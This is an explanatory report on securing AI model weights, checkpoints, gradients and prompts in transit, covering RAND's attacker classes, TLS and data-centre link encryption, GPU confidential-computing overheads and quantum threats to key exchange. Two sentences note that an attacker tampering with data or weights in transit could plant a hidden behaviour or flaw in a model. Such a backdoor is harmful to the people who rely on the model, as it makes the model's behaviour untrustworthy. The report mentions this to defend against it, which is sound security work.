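# Protecting AI model weights and data in transit

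## What AI traffic needs protecting, and from whom?

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model. Developers move this file, and much other valuable data, between chips, buildings and companies. Protecting AI data in transit means stopping outsiders from reading or altering it on the way. The main tool is encryption, which turns data into a form that only the holder of a secret key can read.

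The weights matter most because they condense everything that went into the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the model's structure, which may be possible to work out from the weights. The owner cannot take back a stolen copy or monitor its use.

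### What moves, and over which links

Finished weights are in transit when a developer copies a model from the machines that trained it to the data centres that serve customers, or to a partner that runs it on its own premises. During training, the software also saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model, and RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the copies that security teams forget they have. Gradients are the corrections to the weights that training chips calculate and exchange at each step. Anyone with the starting weights, all the gradients and the training settings could in principle calculate the finished weights.

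Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so keeping it secret often matters less than preventing tampering. An attacker who can insert altered documents in transit may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Prompts and outputs are small by comparison, but they are sent continuously and contain whatever users type, including medical questions, contracts and unreleased source code.

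A link is the path data takes between two chips or machines. The shortest links in an AI system join chips inside one server. Others run between servers in the same hall, between data centres that may be hundreds of kilometres apart, to partner companies' clouds, and over the public internet to users. Guards and locked doors protect the short links, but nobody can guard every metre of a long fibre route, which is often owned by a telecoms company.

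How much protection each link needs depends on the attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for withstanding the most capable states. It calls for encryption even on the connections between chips. Traffic between facilities would pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. For large transfers of weights between the most protected zones, staff would carry encrypted drives instead of using a network. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance connection can hold out against a state, even with several encryptors in series. It is a first version written for an extreme threat and does not describe what companies do now.

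### A one-terabyte example

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion weights and stores each weight in one byte. The file is 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte (1 TB), which is 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it from data centre A to data centre B over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second takes 8 × 10^12 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 20 seconds, ignoring overheads. Over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second, it would take about 22 hours.

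The file's size is itself a defence, since a terabyte is hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Some researchers propose strengthening this defence by capping the total data that may leave a building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models produce, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB, or one hundredth of the example file, whatever the method of attack. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. Any cap is hard to apply to a planned transfer, because the developer has deliberately opened a fast path out of the building and a listener needs only 20 seconds of access to it.

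### How a secure connection works

Symmetric encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. AES, the usual cipher, takes keys of 128 to 256 bits. At a trillion guesses per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^19 years. Symmetric ciphers are fast, so they encrypt most of the data in almost any transfer.

Once the developer has encrypted the terabyte of weights in this way, safety on the link depends on hiding a 256-bit key rather than all 8 × 10^12 bits. But the key is only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to steal than the weights. RAND makes this point about side-channel attacks, which pick up signals that a machine leaks through its power use, radio emissions or sound. Many experts consider such a channel far too slow to leak a whole set of weights, but it is fast enough to leak the key.

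The two machines still need to get the same key while others may be reading the link, and public-key cryptography solves this problem. Each party has two mathematically related values, one published and one kept private. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can work out the private value from the public one. In a key exchange, two machines use such values to agree on a secret that never crosses the link.

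The classic method, Diffie–Hellman, can be shown with small numbers. Machines A and B openly agree on the prime number 23 and the base 5. A secretly picks 7, divides 5^7 by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. B secretly picks 3, does the same with 5^3 and sends 10. A then raises B's number to its own secret power (10^7), and B does the same with A's number (17^3). Both results leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, and 14 is the shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, and would have to find which power of 5 leaves 17 when divided by 23. That takes a minute with numbers this small. Real systems use primes of 600 digits or more, or a related construction on elliptic curves, and their security depends on nobody having a fast way to find the secret power.

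That reliance is a weak point. A large enough quantum computer could solve the underlying math problems quickly, so cryptographers have developed post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones. Conventional attacks have done damage too. RAND cites the 2015 discovery of Logjam, an attack that took advantage of many servers using the same few primes. An attacker could do most of the computation once per prime and then reuse it, and researchers concluded that states might have been able to break a significant portion of the world's secure connections.

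A key exchange alone does not prove to A that the other party is B. An attacker on the link could run one exchange with A and another with B, then read all the data while relaying it between them. To prevent this, B authenticates itself by signing the exchange with a long-term private key, and A checks the signature against B's public key. A certificate signed by an organisation that both sides trust confirms that the public key belongs to B. This protection fails if the organisation does not deserve that trust. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates, and made false ones that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

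For the one-terabyte transfer, the pieces fit together like this:

1. A and B each generate a fresh secret number and exchange the public values that follow from it.
2. B signs the exchange and sends its certificate, and A checks both. Between a developer's own data centres, A can prove its identity to B in the same way.
3. Both machines turn the shared secret into symmetric keys.
4. A cuts the terabyte into small pieces, encrypts each one and attaches a short tag computed with the key. B rejects any piece whose tag does not match, so changes on the way do not go unnoticed.
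5. When the transfer ends, both machines delete the fresh numbers and the keys.

Public-key methods handle only the opening messages, a few kilobytes at most. The last step provides forward secrecy. Someone who steals B's long-term private key next year still cannot decrypt this year's transfer, because that key only signed the exchange and the numbers used to produce the secret no longer exist. In older designs, A encrypted the session's secret with B's long-term public key, so anyone who stole the matching private key could decrypt every recording of B's traffic.

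### Five attackers

An eavesdropper observes traffic without altering it, for instance by tapping a fibre or controlling a router along the route. Sound encryption hides the content of the messages from an eavesdropper, but not their size and timing.

A tamperer changes, injects or drops traffic, or poses as one of the two machines. The tamperer may have an aim other than theft, such as replacing the weights in transit to give data centre B a model with a hidden flaw. Authentication prevents this, although a tamperer can always cut the connection.

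An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption can be broken, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The example file fits on a single portable drive, so storage is no obstacle. Forward secrecy does not help, because the recording includes the public values from the key exchange, and an attacker who learns to solve the underlying mathematical problem can recompute the deleted secret from them. The victim may never learn that this has become possible. By 1974, IBM had found differential cryptanalysis, a technique that undermined most ciphers of its time, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it, but outside researchers discovered it only in the late 1980s. The attacker gains more from data that keeps its value for longer. A model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, but a medical history in a prompt may stay sensitive for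 a lifetime.

An endpoint attacker controls a machine at one end of the link, where the data can be read before encryption or after decryption. This attacker can copy the weights from memory or steal the keys without breaking any of the link's protections.

An insider is someone with authorised access to the weights, the data or the keys. An insider can approve a transfer to the wrong destination, and encryption will not prevent this theft because it only protects the file on its way there.

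A customer can also copy a model by sending it enough queries to reconstruct part of it, or to train an imitation on its answers. Encrypting the link does not prevent this, because the queries are authorised traffic.

### How much of the threat is interception?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the most widely used list of these threats. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and describes 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights. It includes a vector if there was evidence of real use, if multiple experts attested to non-public use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks, physical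 access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

RAND sorted attackers by operational capacity (OC), and matched each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it.

| Class of operation | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | one person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | one capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
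| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest powers | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND places insiders in OC3, the same category as crime syndicates, although insiders have much less money and skill. They start with access, and RAND judged that defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate.

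Only one of the 38 vectors, "eavesdropping and wiretaps", is plainly about interception, and it also includes hidden microphones and people listening at doors. On a generous count, five more relate to encrypted links. These are side-channel attacks and four ways of undermining encryption or authentication (flaws in the scheme, deliberate backdoors, software bugs, and stolen secrets that a protocol depends on).

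A count of vectors does not measure risk, of course, since one open path is enough. RAND therefore also asked its experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 per cent. Some of the scores from RAND:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
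|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Known flaws in software not yet updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

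On these figures, interception is mainly a method for states. A criminal group is more likely to succeed by deceiving an employee or exploiting an old software bug. The scores assume an ordinary technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, as an intercepted password would. So the 5 for wiretaps does not mean that the strongest states can read encrypted weights off a cable. The scores are also rounded summaries of expert opinion from 2024. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, and their views on this category of attack varied widely.

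Encryption in transit is among the most basic requirements in the security levels. SL1 requires at least 128-bit encryption when weights cross an untrusted network, and SL2 prohibits sending them over public or unencrypted channels. The higher levels mostly add controls on machines, buildings and people. SL3 reduces the number of staff with access, SL4 adds hardware that protects the weights even while a chip is using them, and SL5 requires a completely isolated network for storage. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The task force behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

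### Secrets smaller than a file

Like model weights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper are worth stealing. RAND calls these algorithmic insights and extended its framework to cover them in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. It drops some of the earlier vectors, such as password cracking and model distillation, and adds others. Six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of researchers in friendly conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and using the knowledge that former employees take with them.

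Weights are a single digital object that a company can confine to a few guarded servers, but an insight such as a training method may exist as code on a laptop, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the heads of everyone who worked on it. An insight may also be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data or an alarm for large transfers would not catch such a leak.

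Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen insight is little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it in every model it builds from then on.

Protecting data in transit therefore has to cover more than the weights. A developer that encrypts only the 20-second transfer between A and B protects the weights on that link, but not the methods its staff share every day in emails, video calls and code updates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, one for each of the five classes of attacker. The second level already forbids staff to send sensitive insights over insecure channels, and the fourth, meant to counter the standard operations of leading cyber powers, adds post-quantum encryption.

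## How is AI traffic encrypted today, and where is it not?

Large cloud providers encrypt traffic that leaves their buildings, but traffic between the chips of a training cluster often travels unencrypted. The terabyte of weights in the example crosses both kinds of link. The training chips exchange pieces of the model, the cluster saves the result to storage, data centre A copies it to data centre B, and a server in B loads it to answer users' prompts.

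### Inside the training cluster

Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. NVIDIA, the main supplier, connects the GPUs within a server using NVLink. On its H100 chip, NVLink carries up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it could transfer the whole example file in a little over two seconds. Between servers, the traffic runs over high-speed Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

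Normally, a program passes outgoing data to the operating system, which copies it, cuts it into packets and hands them to the network card. The server's main processor (CPU) usually encrypts the data along the way. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this process becomes a bottleneck, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a paper on the network traffic of language models. Clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA). The sending server's network card reads the data directly from memory, and the receiving server's card writes it directly to memory. The CPU hardly takes part, so encryption software running on it never handles the data. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA also has no encryption of its own.

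Sending the data back through the CPU would give up the speed that RDMA provides. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes why clusters need that speed. The GPUs must combine their gradients frequently, which sends bursts of traffic across tens of thousands of chips. A GPU waiting for gradients does no useful work, so a small delay at every step can add days to a training run.

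Network cards can do the encryption instead of the CPU. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents a programmable card that encrypts RDMA traffic with AES as it passes through. The card far outperformed encryption on the CPU. An earlier secure RDMA design reached only 25 gigabits per second, a sixteenth of the example link's speed. Many recent network cards can encrypt traffic that uses the second version of RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), because it wraps the data in ordinary internet packets. Native InfiniBand traffic has a different format, so encryption protocols designed for internet packets cannot protect it.

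### From the cluster to storage

When the cluster saves a checkpoint or the finished weights, it typically sends them to a storage service over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also secures websites. The current version, TLS 1.3, fits the key exchange and authentication into a single round trip:

1. The training server sends a fresh random number, a list of the ciphers it supports and its public value for the key exchange.
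2. The storage server picks a cipher and replies with its own public value. Both sides can now calculate the shared secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The storage server sends its certificate and signs a fingerprint of all the messages so far. If an attacker had deleted the stronger ciphers from the list in step 1, the fingerprints would differ and the signature check would fail.
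4. Each side sends a final code calculated from the shared secret and the messages. The training server can also send a certificate and signature of its own, so that the storage service knows who is writing to it.
5. Both sides derive new keys for the data itself, one for each direction.

TLS then cuts the data into records of up to 16,384 bytes, so the terabyte fills about 61 million records. The sender encrypts each one with a cipher such as AES-GCM, a form of AES that also produces the tag for detecting changes. The calculation includes the record's position in the sequence, so the receiver can detect dropped, repeated or reordered records. Headers and tags add 22 bytes per record, or 1.3 GB for the whole file (about 0.13 per cent). The TLS 1.3 specification advises against encrypting more than about 24 million full records with one AES-GCM key, so a single connection carrying the terabyte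 would have to change keys twice.

Encryption also takes little computing power. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one core of a recent server processor could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM. At that speed, one core can encrypt the terabyte in 72 seconds, and four of a server processor's dozens of cores can keep up with the 400-gigabit link.

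TLS protects the weights only until they reach the storage service, which decrypts them on arrival. To keep them secret from the storage operator as well, the developer must encrypt the file before sending it.

### Between data centres

In October 2013, Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the *Washington Post* that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the links between data centres belonging to Google and Yahoo. Their evidence came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to one document, the NSA had collected more than 181 million records in 30 days. Google already encrypted its connections with users, but that encryption ended at the servers on the edge of its network, which an NSA sketch labelled "SSL added and removed here!" (SSL is the predecessor of TLS). Data then travelled unencrypted between the company's own sites.

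Google began encrypting these links before the report appeared, and sped up the work after the first Snowden leaks in June 2013. In March 2014 it announced that it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres. By the end of 2017, it automatically encrypted all traffic that left its physical control (Google, 2017). Inside its buildings, it generally authenticated traffic but did not always encrypt it by default. According to Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, the company now encrypts customer data within its data centres as well as between them, with some exceptions.

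An operator can encrypt a link between sites at several levels. One option, MACsec, works on Ethernet frames, the units in which neighbouring network devices exchange data. The device at one end of a cable encrypts each frame and the device at the other end decrypts it. Each frame carries a number that the devices must never reuse with the same key. A 400-gigabit link sending the smallest possible frames would use every 32-bit number in about seven seconds, so fast links use 64-bit numbers.

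IPsec protects internet packets and can work across many networks. Two gateways, one at each site, authenticate each other and agree on keys. Gateway A encrypts each whole packet, including its original addresses, and places it inside a new packet addressed to gateway B, which decrypts the original. This adds roughly 55 bytes per packet, about 4 per cent of a standard 1,500-byte packet, and less than a second to the terabyte's 20-second transfer.

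Google developed two encryption systems of its own, ALTS and PSP. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes ALTS, which resembles TLS with certificates on both sides. An internal authority issues the certificates, which identify services, such as a storage system. The ALTS key exchange now includes a post-quantum method. PSP, which Google released publicly in 2022, moves the encryption to the network card and uses a separate key for each connection. The receiving card can recalculate each key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it does not need to store millions of keys. PSP also works for traffic that does not use TCP, the usual internet transport protocol, which TLS relies on.

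| Protocol | What it encrypts | Where the data becomes readable again |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Ethernet frames between neighbouring devices | In each switch or router on the route |
| IPsec between gateways | Packets between two sites | Behind the gateway at the receiving site |
| PSP | Packets between two network cards | In the receiving machine |
| TLS and ALTS | Data between two programs | In the receiving program |

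Operators often combine these. If the developer sends the weights over TLS and the network operator adds MACsec, someone who breaks into a router still finds only TLS records.

Amazon Web Services encrypts traffic between its data centres at the physical layer, and the network hardware in many of its newer servers encrypts traffic between customers' virtual machines with 256-bit keys. Microsoft uses MACsec for customer traffic between its Azure data centres and lets customers switch on encryption between virtual machines.

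Some developers now also spread a single training run over several sites, which sends gradients across long-distance links. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres by dedicated optical fibre for this purpose. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic on these links or pose as one of the sites. Dedicated fibre keeps other customers' traffic off the line, but it can still be tapped, as private links were in 2013.

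### Onto the inference server

The server in data centre B receives the weights, decrypts them in the CPU's memory and copies them to its GPUs over a connection called PCIe. This last link is less than a metre long and usually unencrypted. NVIDIA's newer GPUs can encrypt it in an optional mode that is part of confidential computing, a technology for processing data in hardware-protected areas. In this mode, the CPU encrypts a block of data and places it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it.

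The detour is slow. In different tests, Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second for each GPU, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) had reported a similar encryption speed of 3.36 GB per second.

The example model would fit on eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, with 125 GB on each. If all eight load at once at full speed, loading takes about 2.4 seconds without encryption and 12 to 36 seconds with it. That delay matters little for a server that loads the weights once and then runs for days. Better software can also shorten it. Phala, a confidential computing company, reported in 2026 that it had cut one large model's loading time by a factor of 34, mainly by reusing secure sessions instead of setting up new ones.

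Once the model is loaded, the eight GPUs have to exchange intermediate results over NVLink, the connection between them, for every word fragment they produce. NVIDIA's protection for this traffic depends on the chip generation. For servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, NVIDIA offers a confidential mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink between up to eight GPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs for its latest generation, Vera Rubin. With all three generations, the operator has to switch the confidential mode on.

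Users' prompts arrive over TLS, which typically ends at the provider's front-end servers, as it did at Google in 2013. Their protection between those servers and the GPU depends on the provider's internal encryption.

### What encrypting the links between GPUs costs

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), written before any details of Blackwell's NVLink encryption were public, estimated that such encryption would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing capacity. AES with authentication takes about 75 operations per byte. The H100's NVLink bandwidth is 900 × 10^9 bytes per second in both directions combined, so encrypting traffic at that rate would take 6.75 × 10^13 of the 1.98 × 10^15 operations that the chip can perform each second.

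Measured losses are larger. The best public figures come from two teams that each compared its workloads with confidential computing on and off. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200 chips. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested eight B300s (also Blackwell) and eight H200s.

| Measurement | Off | On | Source |
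|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up data across four B200s | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid |
| Short message between two B200s | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| One training step, 41-billion-weight model, eight B200s | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | Asad and Grunseid |
| Copying from CPU to B300, usual fast method | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | Verma and Drean |
| Copying from CPU to B300, ordinary method | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s | Verma and Drean |

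The first row shows a loss of 16 per cent, although Asad and Grunseid report it as 10 per cent. The training step took 13 per cent longer. If a large cluster slowed down by as much, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. The steps took 24 per cent longer with a more compact number format, which speeds up the calculations but not the communication. Verma and Drean found that training throughput fell by 18 to 32 per cent.

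Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but Verma and Drean conclude that most of the delay comes from the way the chip's secure firmware sets up each exchange. They found that the H200, which does not encrypt NVLink, had almost the same extra delay per exchange (9 to 13 microseconds) as the B300, which does (10 to 15). For large transfers, the H200 kept 94 per cent of its normal bandwidth and the B300 kept 89, so encrypting NVLink may account for only about five percentage points of the loss, though the chips differ in other ways too. Confidential mode on Blackwell also disables a feature that lets the network switch add up data for the GPUs. The comparison favours Verma and Drean's explanation. If they are right, NVIDIA could remove much of the slowdown without giving up encryption.

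Confidential computing slows a finished model less, provided the software suits the hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent in well-configured systems and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent for one large model. All these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, although the two smaller firms also published unfavourable results.

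Neither team measured traffic between servers, where the problem is harder. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks direct RDMA transfers to and from GPU memory, so data for another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over the slow encrypted path. An emerging standard called TDISP would bring network cards inside the protected area and could let data bypass the CPUs, but their system did not yet support it. A developer with such hardware can therefore encrypt the links within each server, but encrypting a whole training cluster would mean giving up direct transfers between servers.

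### What guidance asks for and what companies disclose

Official guidance is firm about long-distance links but vague about traffic inside a cluster. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends protecting data in transit with protocols "such as TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption". It also advises organisations to sign datasets digitally and check that nobody has altered them on the way. The advice is for organisations that use AI in their daily work and does not discuss RDMA or links between GPUs. Google's default is AES with 128-bit keys, which is below the 256 bits named in the guidance but meets RAND's minimum for weights.

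RAND recommends that companies encrypt all network communications by default from SL2 upwards. A later RAND list of controls includes encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and limiting who can transfer them over the network. Neither RAND's summary of the security levels nor the later list specifies a protocol.

The *Cryptographic Protection* section of the draft SL5 standard requires encrypted connections between chips and requires data to stay encrypted from its origin to the chip. The chip would have to cut off the server's access to the chip's memory before decrypting anything. The encryption devices between sites would need certification to level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment.

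Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, published in July 2026, covers AI data centres in general. They list interception between sites as a threat but do not recommend a particular form of link encryption, and they write that AI data centre security lacks established standards. Until such standards exist, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where the networks between AI chips need substitute protections. Work on standards has begun, and the agenda of a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a planned framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026).

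Among the leading AI developers, Google has published the most detail, because it also sells cloud services. But its documentation treats the connections between AI chips as separate from the networks it describes, and does not state whether Google encrypts them. OpenAI argued in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) that weights should stay encrypted until they reach a GPU authorised to decrypt them, but presented this as a goal for the industry. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

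These statements do not specify which protocols the companies use to move weights between sites, whether they encrypt gradients inside their clusters, or whether they use NVLink encryption during training. Some weights may also travel over links that these protections do not cover. A leader of the SL5 task force said in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the practice would probably decline. Weights on a laptop can travel over home and office networks, outside the guarded buildings that operators rely on to protect unencrypted cluster traffic.

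## How soon could recorded AI traffic be decrypted?

Someone who recorded the 20-second transfer of weights between data centres A and B could decrypt it by breaking its key exchange alone. That would take either a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, or a new mathematical method that runs on ordinary computers. For years, companies and governments planned mainly for the quantum computer. Then, in December 2026, two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography the internet relies on.

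### What a quantum computer would break

The public-key method RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Diffie–Hellman and its elliptic-curve version depend on the difficulty of finding a secret exponent. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems quickly.

The algorithm finds out how often a sequence repeats. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, show the steps by factoring 77:

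1. Pick a random number, say 18, and divide each of its powers by 77. The remainders are 18, 16, 57 and so on. They reach 1 at the 30th power and then repeat, so the period is 30.
2. Halve the period and divide 18^15 by 77, which leaves 43.
3. Find the largest number that divides both 77 and 43 − 1 = 42. It is 7. Do the same with 43 + 1 = 44, which gives 11. These are the two factors.

This works because 18^30 − 1 is a multiple of 77 and equals (18^15 − 1) × (18^15 + 1). Neither bracket is a multiple of 77, so each must be divisible by one of 77's two prime factors. Some starting numbers fail, such as 15, whose period of 5 is odd, but at least half work.

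With a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits, the only hard part is finding the period, and a conventional computer has no fast way to do it. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can calculate the powers for a range of exponents in one pass. Reading the result immediately would give only one random power, so the machine first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes most outcomes cancel out and leaves those that fit the period. For 77, a range of 2^14 = 16,384 exponents is enough. The machine might output 3,823, and since 3,823/16,384 is almost exactly 7/30, a conventional computer can work out that the period is 30.

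The same idea breaks the small Diffie–Hellman example, in which A published the number 17 and kept the power 7 secret. The quantum computer calculates 5^a × 17^b for many pairs of a and b, keeping only the remainders after division by 23. Because 17 is the remainder of 5^7, the result repeats when a rises by 7 and b falls by 1, and the computer can use this pattern to work out the secret 7.

Shor's algorithm does not work on AES. The best general quantum attack on a symmetric cipher is Grover's algorithm, a search method that finds one right answer among N possibilities in about √N steps. A 128-bit key would take about 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19, sequential steps, each involving a complete AES encryption. Even at a million steps per second, the search would take about 580,000 years. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. A 256-bit key would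 take 2^128 steps. Recorded AES traffic is therefore safe from quantum computers unless the attacker gets the key from the key exchange.

In TLS 1.3, the key exchange has usually relied on an elliptic curve, most often Curve25519 or P-256, with keys of about 256 bits. RSA is used only in certificates and signatures, so someone who factors a server's RSA key can impersonate that server but cannot decrypt recorded traffic. The exception is traffic from older connections that used RSA to encrypt the session's secret.

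### How large a machine it would take

Physical qubits are error-prone, so a long calculation needs error correction, which combines many physical qubits into a more reliable logical qubit. Most of the running time goes into Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that do the arithmetic.

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a run time of less than a week. His method replaces arithmetic on very long numbers with thousands of short calculations, each using a small prime, that run one after another in the same workspace. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), Sharma and Lau observed that all of these calculations look up values using the same part of the exponent, so one lookup can serve several primes.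 Their version would take 2.7 days with a million physical qubits, or 16 hours with 3.2 million.

Elliptic curves can be broken with a smaller machine because their keys are much shorter. A Google-led team estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in 18 to 23 minutes. They analysed the curve that Bitcoin uses, but the result carries over to similar curves of the same size. They kept the circuits secret and published a cryptographic proof that they had them.

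| Target | Estimate | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 6,189 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | 1,399 | under 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-2048 | Sharma and Lau, 2026 | 1,450 | 1 million | 2.7 days |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 1,433 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200–1,450 | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
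| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 1,462 | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The lowest figures assume hardware that does not exist. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computer maker Alice & Bob, base their estimate on "cat qubits", which resist one of the two main types of error. They assume that a qubit suffers that error only about once in 100 years, a far longer interval than anyone has measured. If the error happened once an hour, factoring RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits.

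Other designs store qubits in single atoms. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve would take 19,000 to 26,000 atoms and breaking RSA-2048 would take 67,000 to 102,000. But operations on atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips. Sharma and Lau calculated that some of the atom-based designs would take 25 years or more to break RSA-2048, though a version that does more work in parallel would take 97 days. Babbush and colleagues consider a machine with half a million conventional qubits more feasible than some of the smaller designs, which need connections between distant qubits that engineers have not yet demonstrated.

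Better algorithms keep lowering the requirements for a quantum attack. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) cite a newer design for attacking the Bitcoin curve that needs 39 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 70 to 90 million. They split the attack into 102 shorter runs of 12 million gates each. This increases the total work, but the machine has to stay free of errors for a shorter time, so an early, less reliable quantum computer might manage it. AI also contributes to this progress, as Sharma and Lau used AI agents to develop their circuits.

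Today's machines are still far from these numbers. In November 2026, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits (Rojas, 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*). The calculation included 468 T gates, the resource-intensive operations from which Toffoli gates are built. At about four T gates per Toffoli gate, Google's faster attack on a 256-bit curve needs some 280 million T gates, about 600,000 times as many as the calculation used. It also needs about 20 times as many logical qubits.

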